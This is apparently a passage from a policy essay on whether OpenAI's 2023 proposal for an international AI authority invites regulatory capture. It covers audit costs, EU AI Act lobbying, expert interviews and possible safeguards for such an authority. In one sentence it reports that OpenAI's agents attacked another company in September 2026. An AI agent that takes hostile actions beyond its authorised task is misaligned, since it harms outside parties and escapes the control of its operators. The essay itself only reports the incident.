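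The word "cartel" fits the 2023 proposal's limit on each company's yearly growth in capability better than it fits the authority. Competitors in a cartel agree to hold back production. Agreeing to limit capability growth would be similar, and it would keep the leading company ahead. A government would need strong evidence of danger before allowing such an agreement.

### A $10 million audit

Suppose an audit costs $10 million regardless of the developer's size, and two developers each keep 15 per cent of their revenue as profit before paying for it.

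| | Revenue of $50 million | Revenue of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Audit as a share of revenue | 20% | 0.02% |
| Profit before the audit | $7.5 million | $7.5 billion |
| Result after the audit | Loss of $2.5 million | Profit of $7.49 billion |

The burden is a thousand times greater for the smaller firm and turns its healthy profit into a loss, but it would barely affect the larger firm. If both have to pay, the critics are right about the effect on competition.

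The exemption removes the problem as long as the smaller firm stays below the threshold, as it probably would have in 2024. Renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million by Heim and Koessler's estimate, more than this firm's entire revenue. With outside investment, the firm might still have trained such a model, and the audit would then have added about 14 per cent to the cost of renting the chips.

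That protection weakens as training gets cheaper. If algorithms triple in efficiency each year and chip prices continue to fall, training a model with the same capability will cost about $4 million after two years. Under a fixed capability threshold, the firm would need an audit costing two and a half times as much as the training run. A compute threshold would exempt the firm, but would also leave an equally capable model unexamined. Once a small firm can afford to train a dangerous model, the exemption cannot protect both small firms and the public.

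In that situation, making the small firm pay for the audit is not necessarily capture. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous if its developer is poor, and the United States does not let small drug companies skip clinical trials. It would be capture if the audit cost far more than its safety benefit justified, or if large developers had designed it to be expensive. A sensible authority would also base the price on the work involved, so that a small developer's simple model did not need an examination designed for OpenAI.

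Another defence of OpenAI is that the heaviest duties would fall on OpenAI itself. This argument is weak for audits, which would cost only 0.02 per cent of revenue, but stronger for limits on release. Suppose the larger firm has a new model that would bring in an extra $5 billion a year, and the authority delays it for six months. The firm would lose $2.5 billion in sales, or 250 times the cost of the audit, while the smaller firm, if exempt, would lose nothing.

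A company that only wanted to keep rivals out would have little reason to propose an authority that could limit the release of its own products. It might accept the risk if it expected to influence the authority's decisions, or if it thought the authority would never exist. But compulsory audits without limits on release would suit such a company much better than the 2023 proposal as written, because the leading firms could easily pay for the audits and would never have to hold back a product. OpenAI has not asked for that combination either, since it later dropped both the audits and the limits from its international plans.

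### Who writes the rules

The second charge can apply even if the rules are not strict. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made it in September 2026, when OpenAI was planning a private standards body with Anthropic and Google. He accused the leading American developers of forming a cartel under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepted that AI needs rules and said the dispute was about who writes them, who has a say and whom they protect. Cohere competes with these companies, but his questions are still fair.

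OpenAI's expertise gives it influence even if everyone behaves honestly. *Law Proofing the Future* observes that policymakers who know they lack knowledge turn to the dominant technology companies, which have it but also have a stake in the outcome. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture need not involve corruption, and warns that AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, any of whom might try to influence a central regulator to slow the technology down. An authority limited to existential risk would give those groups less reason to lobby it, which is a point in favour of OpenAI's narrow mandate.

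The best-documented example of OpenAI influencing a law is the EU's AI Act. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME article, draws on documents that the European Commission released under freedom of information rules. The documents show that OpenAI staff met Commission officials in June 2022 to discuss the draft Act. The company worried that the law would automatically class general-purpose models as "high-risk" and so subject them to strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight.

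That September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The company opposed an amendment that would have classified a model as high-risk for producing text or images that a person could mistake for human work. It also wanted exceptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a person to review, and the freedom to update a model quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first.

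Much of this happened. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk and did not contain the amendment. It gave developers of large "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training data. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported this separate category. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, said that the company "got what they asked for". But Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on developers of general-purpose AI, so these documents don't show how much difference OpenAI made.

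The OpenAI paper that Perrigo reported on predates the company's call for global regulation by eight months and concerns GPT-3, a model that the 2023 proposal would have exempted. OpenAI could consistently oppose heavy rules for GPT-3 and favour them for superintelligence, although Perrigo's report is sometimes taken as proof that the call was insincere. The company said that European policymakers had asked for its views and that the draft law had since changed a great deal.

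The documents are evidence against the charge of keeping rivals out, since the lighter rules OpenAI asked for would also have helped its competitors. But they support the charge about who writes the rules. OpenAI described its own safety measures at length and seemed to suggest these should be enough to keep its models out of the high-risk class. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, summarised the message as "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that OpenAI boasted about its precautions but objected to making them a legal minimum.

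The voluntary first stage of the 2023 proposal works in a similar way. It could produce useful experience, but it would also let OpenAI set the starting point for later laws.

### What 17 interviews found

Wei and colleagues studied how common this kind of influence was in American AI policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with AI policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most were in the United States, and none then worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

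Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions politicians discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy such as private meetings and dinners came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and the selective release of information in nine. One think-tank executive said that companies' voluntary safety policies "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staff member thought large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up.

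Most of the experts who discussed the possible effects of capture worried about weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that this was happening. One of those two said AI developers were not yet trying to create barriers to competitors because their products had not yet succeeded commercially. That reason no longer holds for OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public by late 2026.

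Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding from their results that capture had occurred. The sample was small and not random, and the study covered a period before the United States had major laws on general-purpose AI to enforce. The researchers also caution that capture may look very different in international institutions. Their findings are therefore better evidence of how AI companies seek influence than of what would happen inside an authority like the one OpenAI proposed.

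In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) describe AI companies' control over regulation and public debate as a significant threat to the rule of law.

Wei and colleagues call industry participation essential because regulators need information that only developers have. An authority that excluded OpenAI's engineers from every discussion would probably write bad tests. The authority could instead ask developers for evidence and let people without a financial interest decide what to require.

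### Distant dangers and present products

Critics accuse AI companies of changing the subject by influencing which AI risks get attention. In discussing capture, *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on addiction to AI and the loss of human skills, argues that technology companies have a large influence on how people understand AI safety, and therefore on which problems policymakers tackle first. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that companies sometimes respond to concerns about police or military uses by saying that these have nothing to do with them.

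OpenAI's conduct in May 2023 fits this charge well. On 22 May it proposed an authority for systems that did not exist. Two days later Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, which would apply to systems it was already selling. By 26 May he had withdrawn the threat, saying the company had no plans to leave. Perrigo reports that Altman had "a lot" of criticisms of the law.

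When Europe tried to regulate current models, OpenAI resisted important parts of the attempt, so it was most willing to accept the rules that were furthest from taking effect. This may have an innocent explanation, since a company can support a good law and oppose a bad one, and it may be unable to follow some requirements. In its 2023 proposal, OpenAI also left current harms to national governments and did not ask them to wait.

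Critics returned to this theme in April 2026, when OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper on the economic effects of superintelligence. Its ideas included public wealth funds and a shorter working week. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, who called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He argued that such large changes need years of hard political work and will not just appear as an alternative to regulation. On his view, if OpenAI talks about them without working for them, the result in practice is no regulation.

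Others responded more favorably. Lucia Velasco, who formerly led AI policy at the UN's office for digital technologies, said OpenAI was right that governments had fallen behind and that the paper deserved serious attention, but she also called the company the most interested party in the discussion and did not want it to have the last word. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, thought the paper's suggestions on audits and incident reports were good and more concrete than OpenAI's earlier ones.

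Calvin objected to how OpenAI's leaders spent their money. Goldman reports that Greg Brockman, one of the 2023 proposal's three signatories, was the largest donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports policies friendly to the AI industry. The fund campaigned against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written New York's AI safety law. Calvin also accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine California's SB 53 and of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to target critics, including Encode.

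These are an opponent's accusations, and Brockman's donations are not company policy. The donations are still more revealing than the wording of a policy paper, because laws like New York's are the national rules that OpenAI's plan needed before any international body could follow. Someone who wanted that plan to succeed would have had good reason to support the people who wrote such laws.

OpenAI changed its position in September 2026 and asked Congress for mandatory safety rules after its own agents had attacked another company. A company interested only in delay would probably not have done that. But by then the danger was no longer distant, and binding rules of some kind had become much more likely whether or not OpenAI asked for them.

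### Motives, and the people who share the proposal

The authority might be a good idea even if OpenAI proposed it entirely for its own benefit. Laws requiring seat belts save lives, although the companies that make seat belts profit from them. Andreessen himself accepted that it is not enough to "impugn their motives", and that people should judge the arguments of both Baptists and bootleggers on their merits.

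Motives matter more where a proposal is vague. Readers can judge whether a tenfold lower compute threshold would cover more models without trusting OpenAI. But the 2023 proposal doesn't specify the threshold, the governing board, the funding or the penalties, so readers have to guess what OpenAI would have chosen. Readers who doubt the company's motives have good reason to want someone else to make those choices.

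Similar proposals have come from people and organizations with no stake in OpenAI, including Marcus and Reuel, MIRI, and the governments behind the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI. Marcus has been one of OpenAI's most persistent critics, and MIRI's draft treaty would stop the company's main business. The paper by Ho and colleagues is weaker evidence of independent support because one of its contributors worked at OpenAI at the time.

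Support from independent researchers shows that the idea is not just a corporate invention, but it doesn't fully answer Andreessen. He argues that self-interested companies, the "bootleggers", succeed because sincere campaigners, the "Baptists", give them cover. R Street, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, describes how campaigners who meet lawmakers repeatedly can establish one way of seeing a new technology, and industry experts then shape the detailed rules. The researchers' support is therefore stronger evidence on whether the world needs an authority than on whom its final rules would serve.

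### Safeguards

An agency's design can reduce the risk of capture but can't remove it. The table lists four common safeguards and a fifth that is especially important for AI.

| Safeguard | What it is meant to prevent | In the 2023 proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding | An authority that depends on the firms it inspects | No |
| Limits on staff moving between the authority and developers | Officials who favour a possible future employer | No |
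| Seats for people outside the industry | Decisions by the regulated firms | No seats, only a general call for public oversight |
| Published findings | Private deals and hidden failures | No |
| Guaranteed access to models and records | Inspectors who see only what a company chooses | Partly, through the power to inspect |

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) responds to Demis Hassabis's proposal for an American body that would test frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Most of the body's money would probably come from industry, so that it could afford skilled staff and computing power. The article, written by two former government AI officials and a third author, compares this arrangement to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It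 suggests that companies should help pay for shared testing equipment, but that only money from outside the industry should pay for writing the standards.

In the audit example, a levy of 0.04 per cent of revenue would raise about $20 million, enough to audit both firms. The smaller firm would pay $20,000 instead of $10 million, which would solve the competition problem. But the larger firm would then provide 99.9 per cent of the authority's fee income and could threaten its budget by refusing to pay. Governments could collect the levy as a tax and set the authority's budget separately, so that a dispute with one developer would not leave the authority's inspectors unpaid.

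Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU AI Act that would have covered the company. A waiting period before officials could work for a developer would discourage this. But few people understand frontier models well, and an authority that banned moves both to and from developers would struggle to recruit them. A rule against officials handling decisions about a former employer would hinder recruitment less than a ban on hiring that employer's staff.

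Outside members should outnumber industry representatives on the governing board, as they do at FINRA. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that this may not be enough, because outside members can develop conflicts of interest over time. Requiring them to disclose their income regularly and serve fixed terms would help.

Publication is the easiest safeguard to adopt, but most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that transparency alone would do much to limit industry influence. An authority also could not publish everything it learned about a model that can break into computer systems. It could publish its decisions, the reasons for them and any dissent, while keeping the dangerous details secret.

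Modeling the authority on the IAEA would fill some of the gaps in OpenAI's proposal. Only states fund and govern the IAEA, so companies have no vote and no direct control over its budget, though they can still lobby their own governments. Copying the IAEA would not make inspection findings public, however, because the agency keeps most of what its inspectors learn confidential.
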